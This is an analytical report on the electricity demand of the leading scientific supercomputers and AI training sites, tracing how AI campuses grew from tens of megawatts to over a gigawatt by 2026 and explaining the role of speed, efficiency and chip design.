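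The department had loosened the target by then. Its Exascale Computing Project, which began in 2016, aimed for 20 to 30 MW. Frontier fits within that range, and El Capitan barely does. The department also paid far more for hardware than it had planned in 2010. El Capitan's contract was worth about $600 million. At a million dollars per megawatt-year, five years of electricity for its 30 MW would cost about $150 million, or a quarter of the purchase price. The original plan implied half the purchase price for a 20 MW machine.

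Aurora missed both versions of the target by a wide margin. It draws more than twice as much power as JUPITER Booster for nearly the same score, partly because it reached only 51% of its theoretical peak in the benchmark, while Frontier reached 66%. Even at 66%, with no increase in power, Aurora would need about 30 MW per exaFLOP/s. The rest of the gap must come from hardware that needs more power for the same peak speed.

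### LineShine

LineShine has no GPUs or other accelerators. According to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Guancha, it runs on 304-core Chinese processors because US export controls kept the Shenzhen center from buying American GPUs.

LineShine has no accelerators, yet TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists its efficiency as 52 gigaFLOP/s per watt, only 15% below El Capitan's 61. That difference is much smaller than the older record would suggest. Benhari and colleagues found in 2024 that machines with accelerators were about ten times as efficient as those without, and that the gap was growing.

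LineShine draws record power partly because it is faster. If El Capitan were scaled up to match LineShine's score at the same efficiency, it would draw about 36 MW. That would still be more than any earlier machine at the top of the list drew, though less than Aurora. LineShine's higher speed accounts for roughly half of the 12.5 MW difference between it and El Capitan, and its lower efficiency accounts for the rest.

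### Averages across the list

Averages give a steadier picture of power use than a history of the fastest supercomputers, which depends heavily on single machines. In November 2008, TOP500 reported average power of 2.48 MW for the top ten systems, 1.08 MW for the top fifty and 358 kW for the whole list, with 14 systems confirmed above 1 MW. In June 2009, it reported that the average for the whole list had risen to 386 kW and the number of systems confirmed above 1 MW to 17, while the top-ten average had barely changed, at 2.45 MW.

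Nine machines in the 2026 top ten have a power figure, and they average 22.8 MW, about nine times the 2009 average. This is growth of 14% a year, which is between the two rates for the leaders alone. The remaining machine, Microsoft's Eagle, has 1,800 servers with eight H100s each. At the Brookhaven figure of 8.4 kW per server, plus 14% for network and storage, it would draw about 17 MW. Including this estimate lowers the average to 22.2 MW.

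Power draw varies widely among the world's ten fastest listed supercomputers. Three of them still draw less than 10 MW. Alps in Switzerland draws 7.1 MW, and the oil company Eni's two machines draw 8.5 and 8.7 MW. Eni's newer machine, HPC7, scores 54 times as high as the K computer did, using about 69% as much power.

Power also rose late further down the list. Benhari and colleagues tracked average consumption from 2014 for the top 25 systems and for all listed systems. The top 25 used far more power per machine than the rest throughout. Average consumption stayed almost constant until 2018 and then climbed until 2023, and among the top 25 it had doubled by 2022. The averages exclude machines without a power figure, such as Eagle.

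The combined power of these supercomputers is small compared with that of an AI site such as Colossus 2. If the 2009 average of 386 kW held for all 500 machines on the TOP500 list, the list drew 193 MW in total. The nine machines at the top of the 2026 list together draw 205 MW, about a sixth of Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2.

### The list in November 2026

LineShine kept first place on the November 2026 TOP500 list. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, which TOP500 calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin." There were 45 a year earlier, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). At 27 new systems every six months, replacing the whole list would take more than nine years.

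The fastest newcomer was HANGANG in South Korea, in twelfth place with 343 petaFLOP/s. The combined score of all 500 machines rose by 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaFLOP/s, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). About 21,000 H100s would match that increase of 0.83 exaFLOP/s if each ran as fast as those in Eagle. Colossus had nearly ten times that many chips in March 2025.

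The list's organisers think AI is the reason. They told Network World, in a report cited by 翁, that new hardware is going to large AI clusters and that growth has moved from "capability" systems, built to run one enormous job, to "capacity" systems, built to get through a large volume of work. ServerNews suggests instead that the supercomputer market has matured.

Turnover began to slow long before the AI boom, though AI probably explains some of the latest drop. TOP500 (2020) reported a record low for new entries in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the slowdown to 2008, around when smaller transistors stopped using proportionally less power. Laboratories have reason to keep a machine longer when replacing it brings a smaller improvement.

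### Machines missing from the list

China has several exascale-class systems that it never submitted to the TOP500 list, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), which appeared before LineShine's debut. Their power use is uncertain, but the efficiency of listed machines gives a rough range. One exaFLOP/s would take 19 MW at the efficiency of LineShine, 68 MW at that of Fugaku (2020), which like LineShine has no accelerators, and 165 MW at that of TaihuLight (2016).

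The last figure would exceed the tens-of-megawatts bound, but it is based on the assumption that Chinese engineers made no progress after 2016. A figure between 19 and 68 MW is more likely. A hidden Chinese machine may therefore have drawn more power than LineShine, and the record for scientific machines could be higher than 42 MW or have been set several years earlier than it appears. Only a much larger or much less efficient machine would reach 100 MW.

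Including company clusters would change the list far more. Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* noted in June 2025 that the list lacked machines from OpenAI and from xAI, which then owned Colossus. Eagle's H100s scored 39 teraFLOP/s each on HPL. At that rate, the 200,000 chips in Colossus would have reached 7.8 exaFLOP/s, three and a half times LineShine's score. Communication between chips would slow a cluster that size somewhat, but it would have taken first place even at half that rate.

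Based on the Brookhaven measurements, the servers in Colossus would have drawn up to about 210 MW during such a run, five times as much as LineShine. If xAI had entered the machine in 2025, the power draw of the TOP500 leader would no longer have been in the tens of megawatts.

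## How AI training sites grew from megawatts to a gigawatt

In January 2019, the leading machine for training AI models was Summit, a scientific supercomputer at Oak Ridge. It had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips and a peak power requirement of 13 MW, more than any other top-ten AI machine, according to Pilz and colleagues. China's older Tianhe-2 needed 24 MW but wasn't fast enough at AI arithmetic to rank among the ten. By the end of November 2026, the computing hardware at Colossus 2 had a power capacity of 1,246 MW, nearly a hundred times Summit's peak requirement.

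### AI machines in the tens of megawatts

Until the middle of 2024, the known AI machines also needed only tens of megawatts. The table shows the fastest of them at several dates, measured by peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The power figures are estimates by Pilz and colleagues for the whole facility at its peak.

| Date | Fastest AI machine | Owner | Chips | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
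| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 28,000 | 13 MW |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese government | 108,000 | Unknown |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 38,000 | 40 MW |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 25,000 | 40 MW |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | 300 MW |

Frontier's 40 MW is probably too high, because it uses the same factor of 1.5 that overshoots Oak Ridge's own simulation. Multiplying the simulated peak of 28.2 MW by a PUE of 1.17 would give 33 MW. OceanLight is one of the machines China never submitted to the TOP500. Its processors work mainly as CPUs, and Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to count them as AI chips.

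OpenAI's early clusters were no larger than the scientific machines. Microsoft built GPT-3's cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, each rated at 300 W. Its estimated power is about 7 MW, using the formula from Pilz and colleagues and their PUE of 1.20 for 2020. The Iowa cluster where OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 in 2022 reportedly had 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each rated at 400 W, which comes to about 24 MW by the same formula.

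### The first sites above 100 MW

Colossus had 100,000 H100s by 2 September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Latif and colleagues measured 1,050 W per chip. At that power, plus 14% for network and storage, the cluster would draw 120 MW at full load. Using Nvidia's server rating instead of the measured power raises the estimate to 145 MW. Neither estimate includes cooling.

A Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, may have reached 100 MW a few weeks earlier. In the same data, its computing capacity equaled that of 80,000 H100s on 11 August 2024. If its chips needed as much power as H100s for the same work, its IT power was between 96 and 116 MW. The claim that AI machines stay in the tens of megawatts therefore stopped being true in August or September 2024.

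Colossus doubled to 200,000 chips by February 2025, and Pilz and colleagues estimate that it needed about 300 MW that March. Epoch AI later estimated 280 MW, more than twenty times Summit's requirement. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, reports that according to a May 2025 document from the Memphis utility, xAI was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had asked for another 150 MW. That total doesn't rely on a chip count and matches the 300 MW estimate, although the requested power reflects expected need rather than measured use.

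The power requirement of the fastest known AI machine hardly changed between June 2022 and June 2024, then rose more than sevenfold over the next nine months.

### How Pilz and colleagues measured the trend

Pilz and colleagues compiled the most complete history of this period. They searched Google for phrases such as "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, and used a language model to extract the names of machines from more than 20,000 web pages. They then checked the roughly 2,500 candidates by hand. They also drew on the TOP500, company announcements and records of well-known AI models. The resulting dataset contains 501 systems from 2019 to 2025 and 225 from before 2019.

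A system counted as an AI supercomputer if it contained chips suited to AI training, stood on a single campus and, when it started up, had at least 1% of the speed of the fastest such system at the time. Because the threshold rose with the speed of the fastest system, a cluster that qualified in 2019 might have been far too slow to qualify in 2024.

The trend estimate uses only the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between January 2019 and March 2025. Among these, power grew by a factor of 2.0 a year (90% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.2) and the number of chips by a factor of 1.6 a year (1.5 to 1.8). The remaining factor of about 1.25 a year came from higher power per chip, including each chip's share of server and cooling power.

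Power rose 23-fold from Summit to Colossus in a little over six years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. This is slower than the trend line because the comparison starts with Summit, which was unusually large for its time, as were several other machines from 2017 and 2018. The trend line follows the ten fastest machines, most of which were much smaller than Summit in 2019.

The trend is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Few owners reported power, so most of the power figures behind it were calculated by multiplying chip counts by rated power per chip. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and coverage varies by company. The dataset includes 43% of Meta's reported H100s but none of Apple's, and less than 4% of the chips that Google makes for itself.

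Papillion shows how much these gaps can matter. In the dataset, the fastest machine in June 2024 was Meta's cluster of 24,576 H100s. By August, according to Epoch AI's later work with satellite images, Papillion had more than three times that capacity. Epoch AI renamed the older dataset "GPU clusters" because many of the machines in it do work unrelated to AI, and has since retired it in favour of its satellite-based one.

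### From public laboratories to companies

Companies overtook governments in computing capacity during the same period. In 2019, companies owned less than 40% of the capacity in the dataset, and public bodies owned about 60%. By 2025, companies owned about 80% and public bodies about 15%, with joint projects making up the rest. The real shift may have been larger, since governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

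The speed of the leading company-owned machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for public ones. In March 2025, El Capitan, the fastest known public machine, had 22% of the 16-bit speed of Colossus.

Pilz and colleagues attribute the change to commercial investment. Products such as GPT-3 and GitHub's programming assistant Copilot showed that large models could earn revenue, which attracted investment in larger clusters. Those clusters produced better models, which attracted more investment. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines, cost about $600 million each, while the hardware in Colossus cost about $7 billion. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the capital cost of Colossus's successor, including buildings, at $35.8 billion as of June 2026, roughly sixty times the cost of El Capitan.

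### Past a gigawatt in 2026

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five American sites would pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. The table compares the forecast with Epoch AI's estimates of IT power a year later. The last column shows IT power multiplied by 1.2 and by 1.4, Epoch AI's two default allowances for cooling and electrical losses.

| Site | User | Forecast date for 1 GW | IT power, late November 2026 | Facility power |
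|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | February | 1,246 MW | 1,495–1,744 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | January | 1,037 MW | 1,244–1,452 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | July | 824 MW | 989–1,154 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | May | 676 MW | 811–946 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | March | 636 MW | 763–890 MW |

Two of the five sites had clearly passed 1 GW by late November, and a third, Abilene, probably had. The other two, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta, had not, according to these estimates. The forecast was too optimistic about dates but right that gigawatt sites would arrive in 2026.

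Colossus 2 shows how quickly a company can build a gigawatt site. Workers began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025. The site had 239 MW of IT power by October, 490 MW by April 2026, and 946 MW by mid-June. Its facility power must have passed 1 GW between April and June, two to four months later than forecast. The owner installed its own gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi to supply the site quickly.

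Abilene's computing capacity doubled three times between September 2025 and November 2026, from the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s to just over a million. Amazon's New Carlisle site was probably the first to exceed 1,000 MW of IT power alone. It likely did so around the middle of 2026, since Epoch AI expected in June that the site would reach its present computing capacity later that month.

New Carlisle still ranked first on 6 November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2 about 90 MW behind it, at 946 MW. By the end of the month, the estimate for Colossus 2 had risen by 300 MW and New Carlisle had dropped to second. The gap is well within the estimation error, so the true order could be reversed.

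The lead in computing capacity passed from one AI site to another seven times between August 2024 and May 2026. The TOP500's leader changed only once in that time, when El Capitan replaced Frontier.

Growth has also sped up. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year. That is slightly above the top of the interval Pilz and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, but the newer figure covers only about two years and tracks the record holder, not the ten fastest.

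### Whether a site is one machine

All of the recent figures describe sites, and a site may contain more than one machine. One could therefore defend the tens-of-megawatts claim by arguing that a gigawatt campus is a collection of ordinary-sized machines.

Colossus 2 best supports this objection, because three companies use it and its owner built it in separate parts. SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, described the parts in the filing for its stock market listing. The first cluster has about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", and the second has 110,000 newer GB300s and 220 MW. The next phase was to add at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 MW. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers, and adds power for networking and storage to get 239 MW of IT power for the first cluster.

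Even that first cluster is far above tens of megawatts, with 5.7 times the power of LineShine. The filing describes it as a single cluster, so counting the parts of Colossus 2 separately lowers the record for one AI machine from 1,246 MW to a few hundred.

Other large sites each serve a single AI company: Anthropic at New Carlisle, OpenAI at Abilene and Meta at Prometheus. Each company could still devote part of its site to experiments or to serving customers, and satellite images don't show the division. The older trend has less of this problem. Pilz and colleagues left out 36 systems that were, or might have been, spread over several campuses. They included machines whose networks might be too slow for large training runs, reasoning that an owner can upgrade the network for perhaps 10–20% of the machine's cost.

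The objection is stronger for a single training run. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company machines between 2019 and 2025 were about ten times as fast as the largest known runs required, assuming that a run achieves 40% of its chips' peak speed. Part of that gap arises because they counted each machine's speed at its fastest precision, while many runs used a slower one. Still, a record run probably needed much less than the whole of the largest machine. Some runs, however, have used several campuses at once, reportedly including those for Google's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

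Conventional supercomputers are also shared, so sharing alone doesn't distinguish AI sites from them. Frontier usually runs jobs for many research projects at the same time, and its 24.6 MW is the figure for the whole machine. The HPL run shows that Frontier can put nearly all its processors to work on one problem, but no published test shows the same for a gigawatt AI site. The evidence does show that companies have built AI clusters of more than 200 MW, and campuses of more than 1,000 MW to hold them.

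### Planned sites

Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. On 6 November 2026, these were the largest by expected IT power:

| Site | Expected IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
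| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

These dates may slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027, but a year later it expected completion in the second quarter of 2028.

Companies have announced much larger projects that are further from being built. Musk gave the name Colossus 3 to a proposed campus in Cochise County, Arizona, on 27 November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). SpaceX has asked for up to 6 GW there. The county was due to vote on 9 December, but Arizona's attorney general had asked it to wait. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 and several American partners plan a 5 GW campus for around 2030 and have begun work on the first gigawatt.

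The Arizona request is for about 140 times as much power as LineShine uses. Such requests are weak evidence of what will exist in a few years, because a developer loses little by asking for more power than it ends up using.

### The 9 GW extrapolation

Pilz and colleagues calculate that if past growth continues, the leading AI supercomputer will need about 9 GW in June 2030. It would have two million chips and hardware worth $200 billion. They start from Colossus at 300 MW in March 2025 and apply the yearly growth rate. The 9 GW figure implies growth by a factor of 1.9 a year, slightly below the headline 2.0, which would give 11 GW.

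Small differences in the growth rate greatly change the projection over five years. The low end of the rate's confidence interval, 1.6, gives 3.5 GW in 2030, and the high end, 2.2, gives 19 GW. The projection also depends on its starting point. Colossus was more than seven times as large as the record holder nine months earlier, and extrapolating from that jump means assuming that the next machines will keep building on it.

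The calculation also assumes that training runs keep getting longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year. The largest would then last 16 months in 2030. If companies won't wait that long, they will need even faster machines to increase the computation per run at the same rate.

Pilz and colleagues doubt that any company will get 9 GW at one site. That is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and no known industrial site needs even several gigawatts. They expect power to be harder to find than chips or money, which could lead companies to spread training runs over several campuses. The total power used by a run could then keep growing after the largest single site had stopped growing.

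So far, the largest sites are ahead of the extrapolation, which gave 600 MW of facility power for June 2026 and 1 GW for June 2027. In June 2026, Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power, or 1,135 to 1,324 MW for the whole facility. This was about twice the figure projected for that month and already above the 1 GW projected for a year later.

That lead depends on treating Colossus 2 as one machine. Its largest documented phase has a little over 400 MW of servers, or between 550 and 640 MW for the facility once network, storage and cooling are included. If that phase is a separate cluster, the largest AI machine in June 2026 was almost exactly on the trend. Pilz and colleagues counted systems on a single campus, whereas Epoch AI's newer database also groups nearby buildings that may not share a network, so the change in definition could explain some of the apparent acceleration since 2025.

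The record for a whole site would have to grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year from November 2026 to reach 9 GW by June 2030, which is slower than it has grown so far. At a PUE of 1.2, Fairwater Wisconsin would need about 2.7 GW in mid-2028, more than the 2 GW that the extrapolation gives for that date. The extrapolation gives 5 GW for June 2029, and none of the sites that Epoch AI tracks would be that large. Work on a site for 2029 could still start late, though, since Colossus 2 reached 946 MW less than 16 months after workers began clearing land.

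## Why better performance per watt held one kind of machine steady and not the other

Performance per watt improved at similar rates in scientific supercomputers and AI clusters, so it can't explain why AI sites passed 1,000 MW while the listed scientific machines stayed below 50 MW. The main difference is that the owners of AI clusters bought more computing. A short formula shows how much each factor contributed.

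### Speed, efficiency and power

Performance per watt is a machine's speed divided by its power, so:

power = performance / performance per watt

The same relation holds for the ratios between two machines:

growth in power = growth in performance / growth in performance per watt

A machine ten times as fast as its predecessor draws the same power if it also does ten times as much arithmetic per watt. Power rises only when speed grows faster than efficiency.

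Fugaku was three times as fast as Summit on HPL, the TOP500's 64-bit benchmark. Both machines achieved just under 15 gigaFLOP/s per watt, so Fugaku drew three times as much power. The later Frontier was 2.7 times as fast as Fugaku but 3.6 times as efficient, so it drew about a quarter less power.

The formula is true by definition, so we can't infer causes from it. An owner might choose a speed and accept the power it requires, or set a power limit and buy the fastest machine that stays within it.

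### From ASCI White to LineShine

ASCI White scored 4.938 teraFLOP/s when it took first place in November 2000, according to *ASCI White*, a history of the machine. TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2000 to November 2001* reports that the score had risen to 7.2 teraFLOP/s by June 2001. The machine had 8,192 processors on both dates, so the 46% gain probably came from better software and tuning.

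The table compares the first score with LineShine's. A yearly factor of 1.66 means growth of 66% a year.

| | ASCI White, November 2000 | LineShine, June 2026 | Growth | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPL score | 4.94 teraFLOP/s | 2,198,000 teraFLOP/s | 445,000 times | 1.66 |
| Performance per watt | 0.0016 gigaFLOP/s | 52 gigaFLOP/s | 32,000 times | 1.50 |
| Power | 3.0 MW | 42.2 MW | 14 times | 1.11 |

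At ASCI White's efficiency, LineShine would need about 1.3 million MW, more electricity than the entire United States uses. Efficiency gains made today's supercomputers possible, as is commonly claimed, but speed still grew about 11% a year faster than efficiency, which multiplied power use by 14 in under 26 years.

ASCI White's efficiency is the least certain number in the table. The June 2001 TOP500 list gives no power figure for it, and the 3 MW used here is a round number for the computer that nothing indicates was measured during the benchmark. Starting from the higher June 2001 score barely changes the growth rates, giving yearly factors of 1.66 for speed and 1.49 for efficiency.

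Splitting the period at Roadrunner, the leader in June 2008, shows that the balance between speed and efficiency changed:

| Period | Performance, yearly factor | Performance per watt, yearly factor | Power, yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI White to Roadrunner, 2000–2008 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 0.97 |
| Roadrunner to LineShine, 2008–2026 | 1.53 | 1.30 | 1.17 |

Until 2008, efficiency grew about as fast as speed, so power stayed flat. After that, speed and efficiency both grew more slowly, but efficiency slowed more, so power began to climb. Splitting the period at Roadrunner makes the change look larger than it was, because that machine was unusually efficient for its time. If the split is placed at Jaguar instead, in November 2009, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.75 a year before it and 1.38 a year after, still a marked slowdown.

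### A conflicting growth rate

Pilz and colleagues give a much lower growth rate for the speed of the top scientific machine, a factor of 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023. At that rate, the top score would have risen about 13,000-fold between ASCI White and LineShine, but it rose 445,000-fold.

Their source, *Green HPC* by Benhari and colleagues, reports that HPL scores doubled every 1.87 years on average. That does convert to a factor of 1.45 a year, but the paper doesn't say that the doubling time is for the top machine. It gives only one doubling time after comparing the top machine with the average of the whole list.

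Another table in *Green HPC* suggests that the 1.45 describes the whole list. It gives growth over three periods of four years:

| | 2010–2014 | 2014–2018 | 2018–2022 | Yearly factor over all 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top machine | 13.20 | 4.24 | 7.68 | 1.66 |
| All 500 machines | 7.07 | 4.58 | 3.44 | 1.48 |

The top machine's factors multiply to 430, equivalent to growth by a factor of 1.66 a year, the same rate as between ASCI White and LineShine. The factor for the whole list is close to 1.45 a year.

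Pilz and colleagues use a growth factor of 1.45 a year for scientific machines to show that AI machines, which sped up by a factor of 2.5 a year, outpaced them. The long-run gap was smaller than they suggest, because scientific machines sped up by a factor of 1.66 a year. But their 1.45 is about right for recent years, since the top score grew by a factor of 1.43 a year from November 2014, when Tianhe-2 led, to June 2026.

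### From Summit to Colossus

The AI comparison covers January 2019 to March 2025 and uses Pilz and colleagues' figures for peak 16-bit speed and the peak power of the whole facility.

| | Summit | Colossus | Growth | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 3.46 exaFLOP/s | 198 exaFLOP/s | 57 times | 1.93 |
| Performance per watt | 266 gigaFLOP/s | 660 gigaFLOP/s | 2.5 times | 1.16 |
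| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23 times | 1.66 |

A footnote in their paper gives Summit's speed as 35 exaFLOP/s, which must be ten times too high. Summit has 27,648 V100 chips, each with a peak 16-bit speed of 125 teraFLOP/s, for a total of 3.46 exaFLOP/s. That total also fits the footnoted sentence, which describes Colossus as over 50 times as fast as Summit.

Summit is also on the TOP500, so it can serve as the starting point for both kinds of machine:

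| From Summit to | Precision | Performance | Performance per watt | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 64-bit | 12 times | 4.1 times | 2.9 times |
| LineShine | 64-bit | 15 times | 3.5 times | 4.2 times |
| Colossus | 16-bit | 57 times | 2.5 times | 23 times |

Efficiency improved somewhat less leading up to Colossus than leading up to El Capitan, but this explains only a small part of the difference in power. With the same 4.1-fold improvement, Colossus would still have needed about 180 MW, four times LineShine's power.

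### Why this pair falls below the AI trend

Pilz and colleagues found that the efficiency of leading AI machines grew by a factor of 1.34 a year from 2019 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). At that rate, efficiency would have risen sixfold between Summit and Colossus, rather than the 2.5-fold in the table.

Part of the gap comes from how the two power figures were obtained. The 300 MW for Colossus is an estimate based on chip ratings, with a generous allowance for other hardware. Summit's 13 MW was probably reported by its owner, since the same formula would give 20.5 MW. Using 20.5 MW for Summit would raise the efficiency gain to 3.9-fold, or 1.25-fold a year, which is the bottom of the confidence interval.

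Comparing only the chips avoids this problem. A V100 delivers 125 teraFLOP/s at 300 W, and an H100 delivers 990 teraFLOP/s at 700 W. Efficiency therefore rose 3.4-fold, or about 22% a year.

The rest of the gap probably exists because Summit was well above the trend line at the start. If the line ends near Colossus's 660 gigaFLOP/s per watt, a sixfold rise means it began at around 110, less than half of Summit's figure. Summit already had the best widely used AI chip of its time, which left less room for improvement than a typical leading machine did.

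The published trends don't fit the formula exactly. Dividing 2.5-fold growth in speed by 1.34-fold growth in efficiency gives 1.87-fold growth in power, but Pilz and colleagues report 2.0. Some machines in their data have no power figure, so the three trends may not cover exactly the same machines. The calculated 1.87 is still well within the margin of error for power growth, 1.6 to 2.2.

### Smaller transistors

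For decades, most of the improvement in efficiency came from shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. The power a transistor uses in switching depends on three things:

switching power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance is the amount of charge the transistor stores per volt, and frequency is how often it switches. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that if every dimension and the voltage shrink by a factor *k*, capacitance also falls by *k* and the transistor can switch *k* times as fast. Its power therefore changes by a factor of (1/*k*) × (1/*k*²) × *k* = 1/*k*².

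The transistor's area also shrinks by *k*², so a chip of the same size can hold *k*² times as many transistors and use the same power as before, a relationship known as Dennard scaling. Each transistor also runs *k* times as fast, so arithmetic per watt improves by *k*³. In a typical generation of chips, *k* was about 1.4, so the same power allowed nearly three times as much arithmetic.

Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. At very low voltages, a transistor doesn't switch off completely and current leaks through it. If voltage and frequency stay fixed, shrinking transistors by a factor of *k* cuts each one's power only by *k*. A chip of the same size then holds *k*² times as many transistors and uses *k* times as much power, so efficiency improves by a factor of *k*, or 1.4 per generation. The timing fits the slowdown after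 Roadrunner, though the record of individual machines is too uneven to prove the connection.

The end of Dennard scaling also helps explain why chips now draw so much power. The H100 is eight times as fast as the V100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but it draws 2.3 times as much power. Among the leading AI machines, speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.6 a year and power per chip by about 1.25, so performance per watt grew by only about 1.28.

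### Accelerators, precision and cooling

As shrinking transistors brought smaller gains in efficiency, designers turned to chips that spend less energy on anything other than arithmetic. An ordinary processor spends much of its energy fetching instructions, predicting what the program will do next and moving data around. A GPU applies one instruction to many numbers at once. Recent GPUs also have circuits that multiply small matrices in a single step and reuse each number several times after loading it. Simulations and AI training both use many of these operations, but AI training relies on them more heavily.

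Processors other than GPUs can also gain from these methods. *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026) describes LineShine's LX2 chip as an Arm processor with vector and matrix instructions and fast memory inside the package. The chip delivers 60.3 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic at 690 W, or 87 gigaFLOP/s per watt.

The complete machine achieves only 52 gigaFLOP/s per watt. Its core count implies 45,360 chips, which would draw 31.3 MW at their rated power, or 74% of the 42.2 MW total. In the benchmark, they reached 80% of their theoretical speed:

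87 × 0.74 × 0.80 ≈ 52

Besides using better chips, engineers can raise a machine's efficiency by cutting the power its other equipment uses or by keeping the chips busier. According to TOP500, El Capitan's efficiency rose from 58.9 gigaFLOP/s per watt in June 2025 to 60.9 a year later, because its benchmark score rose by almost 4% while its power use barely changed.

Lower precision has helped AI training much more than simulation. The size of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits and a common 16-bit format has 11, so the 64-bit circuit is about 23 times as large. The reduction for a whole chip is smaller because the amount of data to store and move falls only fourfold.

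Pilz and colleagues report that AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers in the late 2010s and seems to be moving to 8-bit. Their trend of 1.34 a year leaves out the gains from these moves because it measures only 16-bit speed. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If Summit trained entirely in 16-bit and Colossus entirely in 8-bit, efficiency would have grown fivefold from Summit to Colossus instead of 2.5-fold, and speed 115-fold instead of 57-fold. Power would still have grown 23-fold.

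Improvements in cooling and power conversion contributed little. Pilz and colleagues assume that the PUE of AI sites fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025, which reduces facility power by about 10%, or less than 2% a year. Even a perfect PUE of 1.0 would save only another 9%.

### Koomey's law and the recent slowdown

Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, is the observation that the number of computations per joule doubles about every 18 months, which is a factor of 1.59 a year. Like Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, it summarises a historical trend and has no physical principle behind it.

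Between ASCI White and LineShine, efficiency doubled every 1.7 years on average, close to the rate in Koomey's law. But it doubled about every 11 months before Roadrunner and only every 2.6 years since.

The Green500, which ranks supercomputers by efficiency, shows a similar pace for the later period. Benhari and colleagues found that the list's best result rose from 4.5 gigaFLOP/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.4 in 2023. If it had followed Koomey's law, it would have reached about 460. The table compares these rates.

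| Machines | Period | What is measured | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scientific machine | 2000–2026 | 64-bit benchmark, IT power | 1.50 |
| Top scientific machine | 2008–2026 | 64-bit benchmark, IT power | 1.30 |
| Green500 leader | 2013–2023 | 64-bit benchmark, IT power | 1.31 |
| Leading AI machines | 2019–2025 | 16-bit peak, facility power | 1.34 |
| Koomey's law | | Computations per joule | 1.59 |

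The three rates for recent periods are nearly the same, though they cover different years and kinds of machine. The Green500 leader is usually a small system, but Pilz and colleagues note that the list's median seems to have followed the leader closely.

Since 2023, progress at the top of the Green500 has almost stopped. JEDI, a small German test system, ranked first for the second time in November 2024, according to TOP500. It still led in June 2025, with an efficiency of 72.73 gigaFLOP/s per watt, according to Tom's Hardware. KAIROS overtook it in November 2025 with 73.28 (TOP500, 2025), an improvement of less than 1%, and still led in June 2026.

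Benhari and colleagues changed their assessment accordingly. Their 2024 paper *Green HPC* said that efficiency seemed to be catching up with Koomey's law, but their 2025 paper *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* concluded that the best efficiency had stagnated.

The Green500 may have stalled because efficiency is improving mainly in arithmetic at lower precision than 64-bit. The top ten systems on the June 2026 list all use Nvidia's H100 or GH200 or AMD's MI300A, which came out in 2022 and 2023 (TOP500, 2026). Newer Nvidia chips perform worse in 64-bit arithmetic, according to *Nvidia's green500 dominance continues as France's Kairos super takes efficiency title* (2025). Manufacturers now design their best-selling chips for AI customers, who have little use for the chip space that 64-bit circuits take up.

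If 64-bit efficiency stopped improving, an increase in speed would require a proportional increase in power. If speed kept growing at its recent rate of 1.43 times a year, the top machine would need 100 MW in less than two and a half years. Laboratories would more likely accept slower growth, since few could pay for or supply that much power.

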